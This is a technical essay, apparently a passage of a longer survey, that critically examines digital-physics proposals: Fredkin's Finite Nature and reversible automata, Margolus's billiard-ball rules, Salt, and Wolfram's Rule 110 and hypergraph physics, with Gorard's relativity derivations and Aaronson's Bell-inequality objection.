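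Quantum mechanics is the best test of this step because it already has a kind of finiteness. Margolus (2003), in *Looking at Nature as a Computer*, explains that a physical system of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinct states, meaning ones that a measurement can in principle tell apart with certainty. Suppose a photon is confined to a one-dimensional box a metre long whose ends are joined. A whole number of its waves must fit into the box. If its energy is at most 2 electronvolts, its wavelength is at least 620 nanometres, so it has about 1.6 million possible frequencies, and twice as many states once we count its two polarisations. The number of states is finite even though the calculation doesn't put the photon on a grid.

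Fredkin lists angular momentum among the things that turned out to be discrete, but only the results of measuring it are. An electron's spin has two distinguishable states, yet it can point in infinitely many directions, and the theory needs all of them. So his historical evidence supports a finite number of distinguishable states, which physicists accept without giving up continuous equations, but his Finite Nature hypothesis requires a finite number of states altogether. Margolus adds that for most large-scale purposes it makes no difference whether the underlying finite system is classical or quantum. That is a good reason to use classical automata as models, but it also means we can't tell from large-scale physics which kind we live in.

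### From computers to a universal rule

Fredkin infers that the basic process is computation universal from the fact that people have built universal computers, since the laws that allow them must be universal.

The argument fails for a rule in which each cell has as many states as a laptop, changes state exactly as the laptop would, and ignores its neighbours. This is a cellular automaton, since the number of states per cell is huge but finite. Every cell works as a laptop, but no pattern ever has more memory than one laptop, so there are computations the automaton cannot carry out, and it isn't universal in the usual sense.

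The argument also requires that memory and logic gates keep working however many are joined together. All engineering experience so far suggests that they do, up to the sizes anyone has built. Fredkin avoided the difficulty by counting a computer with finite memory as universal. His conclusion does follow in that sense, but it amounts to little more than the claim that the laws of physics permit the computers we have.

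### Determinism and the Engine

Fredkin held that Finite Nature rules out true randomness, because no computer can generate a truly random number from its own contents. This argument assumes that the world is a closed computer, which doesn't follow from finiteness alone. A cell with two states could flip by pure chance and still have only two states.

Fredkin called an automaton's determinism unknowable, because no observer inside it could predict events in detail. To predict the state of one cell in the Game of Life ten ticks ahead, you need the present states of 441 cells, and for a hundred ticks you need 40,401. An observer next to the cell cannot learn the states of the distant cells in time, because information about them travels no faster than their influence. Fredkin concluded that events would look random from inside, as quantum events do, although the rule contains no randomness.

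Fredkin also wrote that an "Engine", a computer that runs the basic process, must exist somewhere outside the universe. He compared it to a computer that simulates the air in a wind tunnel but is not made of the simulated air. This conclusion is his least supported. Life's rule determines what happens to a glider whether or not anybody runs it, and the premise includes no claim about running the rule. Fredkin added that physics is wholly independent of which universal Engine runs it. If so, no observation could reveal anything about the Engine, including whether it exists.

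### How to make any rule reversible

Fredkin's reversible rules owe nothing to these arguments. The method is to let each new state depend on the last two ticks. Take any rule f, reversible or not, and define

new state = f(neighbourhood now) − state one tick ago

where the subtraction wraps round, so that with two states 0 − 1 = 1. Rearranging gives

state one tick ago = f(neighbourhood now) − new state.

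This is the same formula with past and future exchanged, so running the automaton backward never requires inverting f. Toffoli and Margolus compare it with a film of a flying bullet. You can't work out the bullet's motion from one frame, but you can work out the next frame from two, and swapping those two gives the flight in reverse.

For example, f can be XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of a cell's two neighbours is live, and 0 otherwise. XOR alone is irreversible, since an all-live row and an all-dead row both lead to an all-dead row. The example below runs the two-tick version on a ring of five cells, so the first and last cells are neighbours. It starts with an all-dead row followed by a row with one live cell.

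```
tick 0   . . . . .      tick 6   # # . # #
tick 1   . . # . .      tick 7   # . # . #
tick 2   . # . # .      tick 8   . # . # .
tick 3   # . # . #      tick 9   . . # . .
tick 4   # # . # #      tick 10  . . . . .
tick 5   # # # # #      tick 11  . . # . .
```

The leftmost cell is live at tick 4. At tick 3, one of its neighbours was dead and the other, at the far end of the row, was live, so their XOR is 1. The cell was dead at tick 2, so its new state is 1 − 0 = 1.

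Ticks 4 and 5 are enough to recover the earlier ticks. XOR applied to tick 4 gives `. # . # .`. Every cell is live in tick 5, so subtracting it flips every cell and gives `# . # . #`, which is tick 3. XOR applied to tick 3 gives `# . . . #`, and subtracting tick 4 gives `. # . # .`, which is tick 2. Repeating the step gives the single live cell of tick 1 and then the empty row of tick 0.

The rows at ticks 4 and 6 are identical but have different successors, so a single row does not determine the next one. A full configuration of this automaton is a pair of consecutive rows, and every pair has exactly one successor and one predecessor.

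The reversible version of a rule may behave unlike the original. Suppose we treat Life this way and start with a block on two successive ticks. Life would keep the block, but the reversible version subtracts the earlier block, leaving an empty grid. The block returns on the next tick, stays for one more, and vanishes again, and this cycle repeats forever.

Margolus (1984), in *Physics-like Models of Computation*, points out that the method works even when a computer rounds off f at every step. As long as the computer adds and subtracts whole numbers exactly, it makes the same rounding errors when run backward, and the errors cancel. This answers Zuse's worry that retracing a gas would take infinitely many decimal places.

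Margolus observed that a reversible automaton started from a random configuration keeps looking random. Orderly configurations are rare and each has only one predecessor, so very few random configurations can lead to them. Life can settle from a random start into stable and oscillating patterns only because many different configurations can evolve into the same one. In a reversible automaton, interesting histories start from order, such as a small pattern on an empty grid.

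### The logarithm of the cycle length

A reversible automaton on a finite grid must eventually repeat a configuration, and the first one to repeat is the one it started with, since any other would have two predecessors. Every history is therefore a cycle. Fredkin proposed a law of conservation of information in which the conserved quantity is log₂(n), where n is the number of configurations in the cycle.

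The ring above returns to its starting pair after 10 ticks, so it has log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. A live cell followed at the next tick by its right-hand neighbour is a particle that moves one cell per tick. It goes round the ring in 5 ticks, so it has log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits. An empty ring has 0 bits.

This quantity is constant, but only because it belongs to the cycle as a whole, and it behaves quite differently from energy. If two patterns that never meet on a large grid have cycles of 6 and 10 ticks, together they repeat every 30 ticks, which gives 4.9 bits, while their separate amounts add up to 5.9. On an infinite grid, a single glider never returns to its starting point, so n has no value. An observer inside the grid would have to wait for the whole history to repeat before measuring the quantity. Fredkin admitted that he had no good definition of information, and called the law a postulate.

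In a reversible automaton, the present state always contains enough information to reconstruct the past. Margolus explains how this is compatible with the disorder that observers see. Information that starts in one place spreads into correlations between many distant cells, and observers who can act only locally can't use it. He compares this to two copies of a document. A reversible process that handles both copies at once could turn them into one copy and a stack of blank paper, but two separate processes, each handling one copy, could not.

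### Billiard balls and blocks

Ordinary logic gates discard information, so a computer in a reversible world needs gates that preserve it. In 1982 Fredkin and Toffoli designed such gates out of colliding billiard balls. The balls all move at the same speed along the diagonals of a grid, and the presence of a ball at a given point and moment stands for 1, its absence for 0.

Ball A may arrive from the upper left and ball B from the lower left. If both arrive, they bounce off each other and leave on two outer paths. If only one arrives, it continues straight along an inner path. A ball on an outer path therefore means "A and B", and a ball on A's inner path means "A and not B". If A always arrives, that inner path carries "not B". These gates are enough to build any logic circuit, with fixed mirrors to steer and delay the balls. The computer also produces unwanted balls, so it copies the answer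 and then runs backwards, which turns everything except the copy into the original input.

Real balls would ruin this quickly, because each collision between round balls magnifies any small error in their aim. On a grid there are no small errors. Margolus found that a direct translation would need six states per cell and a neighbourhood of 17 cells, and he replaced it with something much simpler. He cut the grid into 2×2 blocks and let the rule rewrite a whole block at a time:

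- One live cell in a block moves to the opposite corner.
- Two live cells on a diagonal move to the other diagonal.
- Any other block stays as it is.

On alternate ticks the blocks shift by one cell across and one down, so that influence can pass from block to block. Different blocks always have different results, so the rule is reversible, and the number of live cells never changes. A lone live cell travels along a diagonal at one cell per tick. A ball is two such cells, one two steps behind the other. Here two balls meet:

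```
tick 0       tick 1       tick 2       tick 3       tick 4
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . #
# . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . # .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . # . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .    . . # . .
. . # . .    . . # . .    . # . . .    . # . . .    . . . . .
. . # . .    . . # . .    . # . . .    . # . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . # . . .    . . # . .    . . . . .    . . # . .
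# . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . # .    . . . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . #
```

At tick 0 the leading cells are side by side in one block, so they stay put while their followers catch up. At tick 1 each leader is diagonally opposite its own follower, and both pairs switch diagonals. By tick 4 the upper ball, which had been moving down and to the right, is moving up and to the right. The lower ball does the opposite. The collision delays both balls slightly, and circuit designers have to allow for the delay. Margolus treated the live cells as energy, which is kinetic while they move and potential while they pause.

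The mirrors in this world are 2×2 squares of live cells, each lying across the boundary between two blocks. At every tick such a square puts two adjacent live cells into each of two blocks, and the rule leaves those blocks unchanged whatever else is in them. So nothing can damage a mirror, and because the rule is reversible, nothing can have made one. In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson gives impenetrable walls as a reason why a reversible, computation universal rule may not let its inhabitants do everything one might expect.

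This also shows that an automaton's universality is little evidence that it resembles our world. A computer built with these mirrors must have had them since the beginning of time, whereas the parts of our computers are made in factories.

### Salt

Fredkin tried to do better with his later automata, which he called Salt. Their cells fill a three-dimensional grid in which even and odd cells alternate, like the sodium and chloride ions in table salt. Miller and Fredkin's *Two-state, Reversible, Universal Cellular Automata In Three Dimensions* describes a rule with a six-step cycle. In each step, only one kind of cell can change, and only within parallel planes of one orientation. Two cells of that kind that touch diagonally swap states if a live cell of the other kind lies a chess knight's move from both, unless either cell is also due to swap with another. The cells that decide the swaps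 do not change during the step, so repeating the step undoes it, and the whole rule is reversible.

The simplest glider consists of one even and one odd live cell, a knight's move apart. The cells take turns swapping past each other, so the pair moves one cell diagonally every six steps. Gliders bounce off single cells and off each other, which is enough to build the gates of a billiard-ball computer. They can also move single cells and leave new ones behind at a distance. Miller and Fredkin therefore suggest that a machine in this world could build other machines anywhere, though they offer evidence rather than proof.

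In some respects the patterns resemble particles. In *Circular Motion of Strings in Cellular Automata, and Other Surprises*, Miller and Fredkin (2012) joined more cells into strings and found some that move within a plane at a third, a half and two thirds of the speed of the two-cell glider, which moves at the maximum possible speed. A string of 11 cells held at both ends vibrates with a period of 72, 36 or 24 steps, depending on how it starts, and these periods are in the same ratios as those of a plucked string's three lowest harmonics.

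Two gliders can't merge into a single slower glider, because the reverse would be a slower glider splitting in two on its own, which never happens. Three gliders can produce a slower one, because a two-cell glider also leaves the collision and carries away the information needed to reverse it. Similarly, two free atoms can bind into a molecule only if a third body or some light carries off the surplus energy.

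Miller and Fredkin also found a ten-cell pattern that runs for almost 9,000 steps and then emits a glider, leaving eight cells that repeat every 36 steps. Run backwards, it emits a glider too, so any such pattern must have come from a collision. It is hard to tell in advance whether a given pattern will break up this way. One 15-cell pattern ran for 140 million steps without repeating or breaking up.

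Two of their headline results are weaker than they look. One is circular motion. Three cells in two different planes travel round a rough hexagon in 60 steps, and longer strings come closer to a true circle. An eight-cell string has a radius of 11.32 cells and takes 330 steps. This is surprising, since most grids don't produce anything so round. But these strings circle in empty space with no force acting on them. A real body with no force on it moves in a straight line, so a free particle that circled for ever would violate conservation of momentum. A round path also doesn't mean that all directions are alike, since the simple gliders can still move only in a fixed list of directions.

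The other is decay. Miller and Fredkin scattered 200 live cells at random over a 32×32×32 grid with opposite faces joined and let it settle for 50,000 steps. Over the next 800,000 steps, they recorded how long each circling three-cell string survived. The number of survivors fell exponentially, as it does for radioactive atoms. But a three-cell string left alone circles forever, so the strings must have ended when something hit them. Any group of objects with a constant chance of being hit per step will decline exponentially. The strings' half-life therefore depends on how crowded the grid is, while that of a radioactive nucleus hardly depends on its surroundings.

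### The preferred frame and quantum mechanics

Fredkin addressed the conflict with relativity directly. For a particle to keep a steady velocity, he argued, some process must use the information that represents its velocity to change its position. That process needs a reference for the velocity, so there must be a fixed reference throughout space, which he called a metric.

Fredkin's claim is right for an automaton on a fixed grid, where the grid itself is the preferred frame. But discreteness alone doesn't imply a preferred frame, since a random scatter of points in space-time can avoid one. Such a scatter isn't quite a counterexample to Fredkin, because Finite Nature requires an upper limit on the number of points in a region, and the scatter has none.

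Fredkin acknowledged that no experiment had detected the metric. He also found it hard to see why particles should be able to use it while larger things could not. This makes the objection worse, because if nothing forbids access to the metric, experiments ought to find it, and he described no mechanism that would hide it. If his grid slowed light as a simple cubic lattice would, the cosmic-ray and gamma-ray limits would exclude the coarsest twelve of the twenty powers of ten in his range of possible sizes. A finer grid would still have to explain why all particles share one top speed. Salt doesn't help explain this. A three-cell string can either stand still or move, and a collision can switch it between the two, but a two-cell glider always moves at the same speed.

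Fredkin's reply to quantum mechanics was that unknowable determinism has the same result as quantum randomness. Unknowable determinism could reproduce the randomness of a single measurement, but it does not help explain the correlations between distant measurements, because Bell's inequality rests on the same assumptions whether or not anybody can know the hidden states. Fredkin does not mention Bell's inequality in *Finite Nature*. He wrote that if Finite Nature is true, "we may be able to derive" quantum mechanics from Digital Mechanics, and that attempts to reconcile the two were making steady progress. Twenty years later, the Salt results he and Miller reported included vibrating strings and exponential decay, but no interference and no violation of a Bell inequality.

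## Wolfram's simple programs and rewriting networks

Zuse and Fredkin designed rules to behave like physics, whereas Stephen Wolfram began by running the simplest rules he could list and looking at what they did. He had studied one-dimensional automata since the early 1980s, and in 2002 he published *A New Kind of Science*, a book of nearly 1,300 pages on these automata and many other subjects. In it he treats every process, natural or artificial, as a computation. He argues that very simple rules can produce behaviour as complex as any in nature, and that the universe itself may run on such a rule. For physics, though, he replaced the grid with networks that rewrite themselves.

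### Rule 110

The simplest automata in the book are rows of live and dead cells in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 110, a live cell dies only if both its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive only if its right-hand neighbour is live. Here is what happens to a single live cell:

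```
tick 0   . . . . . . . #
tick 1   . . . . . . # #
tick 2   . . . . . # # #
tick 3   . . . . # # . #
tick 4   . . . # # # # #
tick 5   . . # # . . . #
tick 6   . # # # . . # #
tick 7   # # . # . # # #
```

The pattern grows by one cell per tick on the left. On a larger scale, gliders appear and collide against a repeating background.

Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 is computation universal by using its gliders to imitate cyclic tag systems, which are themselves universal. A cyclic tag system consists of a string of digits and a list of words used in rotation. At each step, the system deletes the first digit of the string and, if it was a 1, adds the current word to the end. With the words 10 and 0, the string 11 becomes 110, then 100, then 0010, then 010. In Rule 110, stationary gliders store the string and moving gliders bring in the words.

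In his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted the proof but pointed out two drawbacks. To run on Rule 110, a program must first be translated into an extremely complicated starting row, and the translation known at the time made the computation exponentially slower. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006, but the complicated starting row remains. Aaronson concluded that searching for very short programs may only replace a hard search among programs with a hard search among ways of encoding the problem.

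### Computational irreducibility

For some automata, we can work out a cell's state without running every tick. One example is XOR, where a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. If we start with a single live cell, then after t ticks the cell 2k − t places to the right is live if t has a 1 in binary wherever k does. One million has a 1 in the place worth 524,288, so setting k = 524,288 shows that the cell 48,576 places to the right is live after a million ticks. Finding this by running the rule would take up to a trillion cell updates.

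Wolfram claims that most complex behaviour cannot be predicted by a shortcut, and calls this computational irreducibility. *Stephen Wolfram's Science* explains his reasoning that if nature is full of universal computers, there will often be no faster way to learn what a natural system will do than to let it run.

Part of this has been proved. No general procedure can answer every question about the unlimited future of a universal automaton, such as whether any given Life pattern will eventually die out. Shortcuts also fail for some predictions over a limited time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that no program can finish certain computations much faster than a given time, and a rule that simulates computers without much delay must carry out some of these computations.

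These theorems show that a rule has some starting configurations without shortcuts, but not that a given history lacks one. Rule 30 produces a random-looking column of cells below a single live cell. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for a proof that finding the nth cell of this column takes work at least proportional to n. The column's random appearance doesn't prove this, but Wolfram believed it was true.

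### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram's most general claim, the principle of computational equivalence, is that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. A storm, a brain and Rule 110 would all be equivalent to a universal computer. Wolfram acknowledged that the principle is "far from obvious" to people trained in traditional science, but expected it to seem almost obvious eventually.

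The Principle of Computational Equivalence remains a vague conjecture. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* points out that *A New Kind of Science* never states it formally. The XOR rule draws an intricate pattern of nested triangles but isn't universal. Defenders can exclude it as obviously simple only if they can say which rules are obviously simple before testing them. Of the 256 elementary rules, only Rule 110 and its three equivalents, which swap left with right, live with dead, or both, have been proved universal.

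In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems of intermediate difficulty. No program can solve these problems, but a machine that could solve them still could not determine, for every program, whether it stops. The examples are artificial, so Wolfram's principle can still hold if "almost all" excludes them.

Aaronson regarded the principle as conventional wisdom in computer science, and doubted that it gave any new insight into which problems are hard. Wolfram suspected that it is very hard, even for simple automata, to decide whether some starting configuration leads to a given later one. Aaronson showed that such problems are usually easy for Rule 110, so any hard cases must be rare. A grid of n cells has 2ⁿ configurations, and each leads to exactly one configuration t ticks later. On average, then, a configuration has one ancestor t ticks back, and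 most have few enough that a computer can trace them all.

### From a grid to a network

Jonathan Gorard, who worked out much of the mathematics of Wolfram's later physics project, gives the reason for abandoning cellular automata in *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (2020). He argues that an automaton already contains too much to be a minimal model of the universe, because it has a rigid array of cells and treats space and the states of the cells as separate things. Wolfram makes the same point more generally in *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* (2020). He expects that if a simple model exists, almost nothing we perceive, including space and time, will be recognisable in it.

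In 2002 Wolfram proposed a network of points, each with three links. The points hold no values. In this model, space is the pattern of links, and a particle is a tangle in that pattern. The 2020 version allows a link to join any number of points, which makes the network a hypergraph. Space and everything in it change when a rule replaces one small piece of the network with another.

Much of this was already familiar in the study of quantum gravity. Aaronson noted that in 1997 Fotini Markopoulou and Lee Smolin had described space-time as a causal network produced by rewriting graphs, and that others had already defined the dimension of a network and treated particles as defects in it. The main difference was that Wolfram's version was not quantum. Leo Kadanoff, reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, complained that it also failed to tell readers about earlier work on automaton models of fluids.

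### Two updates by hand

A state in the 2020 model is a list of relations between elements. Write {1,2} for a link from element 1 to element 2, where the numbers are only labels. The rule in Wolfram Institute's *Beginning of the Universe* is

{x,y}, {x,z} → {x,z}, {x,w}, {y,w}, {z,w}

The rule applies to two links that start at the same element x, one to y and one to z. It deletes the link to y, keeps the link to z, creates a new element w, and links x, y and z to w.

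Start with {1,2} and {1,3}. With x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, the new element is 4. After this update, only element 1 has two outgoing links, to 3 and to 4, but either of them can play the part of y:

```
start                 {1,2} {1,3}
update 1              {1,3} {1,4} {2,4} {3,4}
update 2, with y = 3  {1,4} {1,5} {3,5} {4,5} {2,4} {3,4}
update 2, with y = 4  {1,3} {1,5} {3,5} {4,5} {2,4} {3,4}
```

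The two results differ only in whether element 1 links to 4 or to 3. Relabeling the elements can't turn one network into the other, because an element in the first has four links and no element in the second has more than three. Unlike a cellular automaton's rule, a rewriting rule doesn't determine a single next state unless we also specify which match to use and when.

### The causal graph and causal invariance

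Wolfram gets around this problem by looking at which updates depend on which. *Minimal Four Color Holoraumy and Wolfram's "New Kind of Science" Paradigm* (2024) uses a simpler rule, {x,y} → {x,y}, {y,z}, which adds a new element z to the end of every link. The first step turns {1,2} into {1,2} and {2,3}. The second step applies the rule to both links and gives {1,2}, {2,4}, {2,3} and {3,5}.

We have now applied the rule three times, and each application is called an event. The two events in the second step each use a link that the first event produced, so both depend on it. Neither depends on the other, so we can carry them out in either order. The causal graph has a point for every event and an arrow from each event to any later event that uses something it produced. In this example, the graph is a tree that splits in two at each event.

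A rule is causally invariant if every possible order of updates eventually gives the same causal graph. The rule that lengthens links has this property because each update uses only one link, so two possible updates never overlap. More generally, a rule is causally invariant if the pieces of network it can apply to never overlap. Many rules lack this property. For example, suppose a rule replaces AB with A and BA with B in a string of letters, and we start with ABA. Replacing the first two letters gives AA, which cannot change further, while replacing the last two gives AB, which then becomes A.

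### Relativity from the order of updates

In relativity, observers moving at different speeds agree on which events could have influenced which, but they can disagree about the order of two events if neither could have influenced the other. Gorard identifies an observer's "now" with a slice through the causal graph, meaning a set of events that don't depend on one another. Observers who slice the graph differently see the updates happen in different orders. If the rule is causally invariant, they all share the same causal graph, and he takes this to be the discrete form of the principle that the laws of physics are the same for everyone.

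Gorard illustrates this with the string rule AB → BA, applied to a long string of repeated ABs. Each event moves an A past a B. The A comes from one earlier event and the B from another, and the two letters then go to two different later events. The rule is causally invariant, and its causal graph is a regular lattice of diamonds, in which each arrow leads one step left or one step right. He then redraws the lattice for an observer moving at 5/13 of the maximum speed, and causes still come before their effects.

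But relativity also requires moving clocks to run slow. Suppose that a clock ticks once at each event on its path. While a clock at rest takes 13 steps right and 13 left, one moving at 5/13 of the maximum speed takes 18 right and 8 left, so both tick 26 times. In relativity, the time that passes for a clock is proportional to the square root of the product of its steps right and steps left, which is √(13 × 13) = 13 for the clock at rest and √(18 × 8) = 12 for the moving one. The moving clock should therefore tick 1/13 fewer times, but on this lattice it ticks just as often. So the causal graph has a preferred frame even though the rule is causally invariant.

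Gorard's derivation avoids this problem because he places the events on a grid and applies relativity's formula for separation to their coordinates. The formula is correct, but he takes it from relativity, not from the graph. A realistic clock would be a large pattern, and its ticking might slow with motion for some other reason, but then that reason, not causal invariance, would explain relativity.

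A causal graph that resembled the random scatter of causal set theory would do better, since the longest chain of events between two distant points in such a scatter grows in proportion to the proper time between them. *Axiomatic Quantum Field Theory in Discrete Spacetime via Multiway Causal Structure* (2023) converts the model's causal graphs into causal sets, which lets researchers test a given rule for this property. *Pregeometric Spaces from Wolfram Model Rewriting Systems as Homotopy Types* (2021) describes the connection between causal invariance and the symmetries of space-time only as a belief.

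### Dimension, curvature and Einstein's equations

A network has no built-in dimension, but we can measure one by counting the number N(r) of elements within r links of a chosen element. If N(r) grows like rⁿ, the network has dimension n. A square grid has 221 points within 10 links of a given point and 841 within 20, which is 3.8 times as many. Going from 100 to 200 links multiplies the count by 3.98. This ratio approaches 4 = 2² as r grows, so the grid has dimension 2. The rule {x,y} → {x,y}, {y,z} gives no finite dimension, because element 2 gains a new neighbour at every step and has 101 after 100 steps.

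Having the right dimension doesn't make a network look like ordinary space, as Zuse's diamond-shaped pulses showed.

Curvature appears as a correction to the count:

N(r) ≈ a rⁿ (1 − R r² / (6(n + 2)))

where R is the curvature and a is a constant. On the surface of the Earth, a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres has about 0.2% less area than on a flat map. A flat network of hexagons becomes curved like a sphere if some of the hexagons are replaced by pentagons, and like a saddle with heptagons.

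Gorard applies the same idea to the causal graph by counting the events in the cone that spreads from a single event. He adds up the curvature corrections over all events and directions. He then assumes that the rule keeps the dimension of the causal graph from growing or shrinking indefinitely, and interprets this to mean that small changes in the geometry must leave the total curvature unchanged. In the limit of a very large graph, the total becomes the quantity from which David Hilbert derived Einstein's equations for empty space in 1915, and the condition becomes those equations.

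Gorard's result depends on four assumptions. The rule must be causally invariant and must preserve dimension, its causal graph must become a smooth space-time at large scales, and its behaviour must be irregular enough for averages over events to turn into integrals. Gorard doesn't derive the last two from the rule. He compares the argument to deriving a fluid's equations from its molecules, but physicists know what a fluid's molecules are and how they collide.

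Gorard's derivation of Einstein's equations depends mainly on the assumption about dimension, which seems too weak. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional even though it is curved everywhere. Gorard can reply that for large r, the number of points within distance r on a sphere grows more slowly than r², so overall curvature looks like a loss of dimension. But this restricts only a single overall quantity, whereas Einstein's equations hold at each point.

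Showing that one rule satisfies Einstein's equations would be more convincing. According to *Non-Vacuum Solutions, Gravitational Collapse and Discrete Singularity Theorems in Wolfram Model Systems* (2023), a "somewhat complex" procedure can construct rules that provably do so in the limit. This shows that the framework can accommodate general relativity. The original hope was to find that a simple rule, chosen without Einstein's equations in mind, leads to them, which would be more impressive.

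The account of matter is less developed. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Visual Summary* defines energy as the flow of causal arrows through a slice, and particles as persistent structures in the network. Gorard's example of such a structure is a tangle in a network that could otherwise be drawn on paper without crossings. Any crossing that cannot be removed comes from one of two basic tangles, such as the one in the puzzle of connecting three houses to three utilities. If a rule never creates or removes crossings in the rest of the network, a tangle can vanish only by meeting another. But a three-dimensional grid can't be drawn without crossings either, so it is full of such tangles before any particle is added. Gorard hopes to replace the no-crossings condition with some other property that rules could preserve.

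### All histories at once

In 2002 Wolfram wanted only rules that give one causal network. The 2020 project also uses rules that branch. A multiway graph has a point for every state that any order of updates can produce, and an arrow for every update. In the example above, the graph goes from the starting state to one state, which then leads to two different states. Some of its branches may meet later.

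Gorard's *Some Quantum Mechanical Properties of the Wolfram Model* compares the set of branches to a quantum superposition. It models measurement with completion, a technique from computer algebra that adds rules so that separate branches lead to the same result. For example, the string ABA has one history that ends in AA and another that ends in A, and adding the rule AA → A makes them agree. In Gorard's account, an observer does something similar to the branches of the world, and so experiences a single history. In *Quantum Mechanics*, a set of short answers to common questions, Gorard (2020) calls states entangled if they share an ancestor in the multiway graph.

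Quantum mechanics involves more than branching, however. When light passes through two slits, some points on a screen stay dark even though either slit alone would light them. Quantum theory explains this by giving each path an amplitude, which can be positive, negative or complex, so two paths can cancel. Path counts in a multiway graph are positive whole numbers, so they can only add. If three paths lead to a state through one slit and four through the other, the total is seven.

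The model therefore needs a source of amplitudes. Gorard says that interference is a by-product of completion, and claims to prove that the geometry of the multiway graph approaches that of the space of quantum states. On the project's online forum, Bulanchuk tried to build a quantum random walk and found that the paths between any two points all had the same length and so the same phase, which would make the walk classical. Someone replied that Gorard's note on interference was "highly speculative" and that not everyone agreed with his approach. *Investigating Quantum Interference Effects in Wolfram Models* (2020) suggests producing the interference pattern by describing the experiment in ordinary physics and then simulating it on the model, which is possible because the model is universal. The same method would work in Life, which is also universal.

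### Aaronson's argument

In 2002, Wolfram tried to account for quantum correlations without any branching. He suggested that when two particles collide, a few links that bypass ordinary space may remain between them after they separate. Aaronson used a game form of the CHSH inequality to argue that no such links can account for the correlations.

Alice and Bob are far apart. Each receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and must answer with a bit before any signal could pass between them. They win if their answers match, unless both received 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. If they can only agree on a strategy beforehand, they win at most 75% of the time, which they can achieve by always answering 0. If they also share entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time.

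Suppose Alice and Bob are two regions of a Wolfram network, with any number of threads between them. Observers moving in one direction will see Alice answer before Bob receives his bit, while observers moving the other way will see Bob answer first. If there is no preferred frame, the network must be able to update in either order.

If Alice answers first, no update has yet touched Bob's bit, so her answer can depend only on her own bit and on what the network already contained. The same is true of Bob if he answers first. Causal invariance requires both orders to give the same answers, so neither player's answer ever depends on the other's bit. This is equivalent to agreeing on a strategy beforehand, so they can win at most three quarters of the time. Neither the threads nor any randomness in the network raises that limit.

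Aaronson concluded that a model of this kind must give up at least one of these claims:

- the rule is causally invariant
- no frame is preferred
- the model violates Bell inequalities
- an update always acts on one definite network, and not on a probability distribution or superposition of networks

The argument does assume statistical independence. A superdeterminist would deny that, but Wolfram's threads were meant to make such a denial unnecessary.

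Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied by email that one update might span a thread and include both measurements, so that neither would come before the other in any order. Aaronson answered that this brings back a preferred frame, because only some observers would see the event happen in both distant places at once, while others would see it happen at two different times. He repeated the argument in his 2004 thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*.

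The 2020 project handles Bell's theorem differently, by allowing causal connections between events on different branches of the multiway graph (Gorard 2020, *How can your models be consistent with Bell's theorem?*). Two events can be close together in the space of branches but far apart in ordinary space. Gorard writes that this makes the theory openly nonlocal and lets it violate the CHSH inequality in much the same way as de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which a wave guides the particles and a measurement in one place can immediately affect a particle elsewhere.

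In Aaronson's terms, Gorard gives up the claim that an update acts on one definite network. Aaronson had written that current physics also gives up this claim, so his proof doesn't rule out the new model. It does rule out the 2002 model, which Gorard's answer doesn't defend.

Gorard also has to show that connections between branches give the quantum value and can't carry messages. It isn't enough for the new model to exceed the CHSH limit of 2, because theories with unrestricted connections between the laboratories can reach 4, well above the quantum maximum. The comparison with de Broglie–Bohm theory raises a further problem, because the usual versions of that theory need a preferred frame, even though no experiment can reveal it.

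Gorard's two main results are also in tension. His derivation of general relativity requires a causally invariant rule, while his account of quantum mechanics uses rules that are not causally invariant. He tries to reconcile them by letting observers impose an "effective" causal invariance through completion. But completion adds rules, so he would need to show that the derivation of Einstein's equations still works for what the observers see. Until somebody does this for a specific rule, the model has proposed routes to relativity and to quantum mechanics, but no single rule that gives both.

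### Missing predictions

Aaronson complained in 2002 that Wolfram claimed to have technical details supporting his physics but had left them out of his book. The 2020 papers supplied many of them. The three main papers appeared in *Complex Systems*, Volume 29, Issue 2, a journal that Wolfram founded. Criticism then shifted to the lack of numerical results. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, told *Scientific American* in 2020 that he saw no sign that rules of this kind could match the precision with which experiments have confirmed quantum physics and general relativity. Nobody in the project had derived the mass of a particle or the strength of a force.

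Computational irreducibility is one reason it is hard to find a rule that produces our universe. If each causal arrow is as long as the Planck length, a region the size of a proton contains about 10⁵⁹ points. Nobody can run a candidate rule until protons appear, and if the rule is irreducible there is no general way to skip ahead. The project therefore has to work from properties that many rules share, such as causal invariance, and such arguments can't pick out our universe. The discreteness may also be undetectable. Gorard gives the Planck scale as an upper limit on the length of an arrow and says the true length could be far smaller, in which case tests with gamma-ray bursts would find nothing.

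Other proposals stop short of being predictions. Gorard suggests that the universe began with a huge number of dimensions, which would have let distant regions influence each other before the number fell to three. He says observations couldn't distinguish this from inflation, the standard theory of a brief period of extremely rapid expansion. He also expects Einstein's equations to need small corrections, which Wolfram has connected with dark matter, but Gorard left calculating them to later work.

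The project did make one surprising prediction in 2020, that once we ignore sufficiently fine detail, quantum computers will efficiently solve only the problems that ordinary computers can. Most computer scientists expect quantum computers to efficiently solve more. Even a large working quantum computer would not quite disprove the prediction, since nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly.

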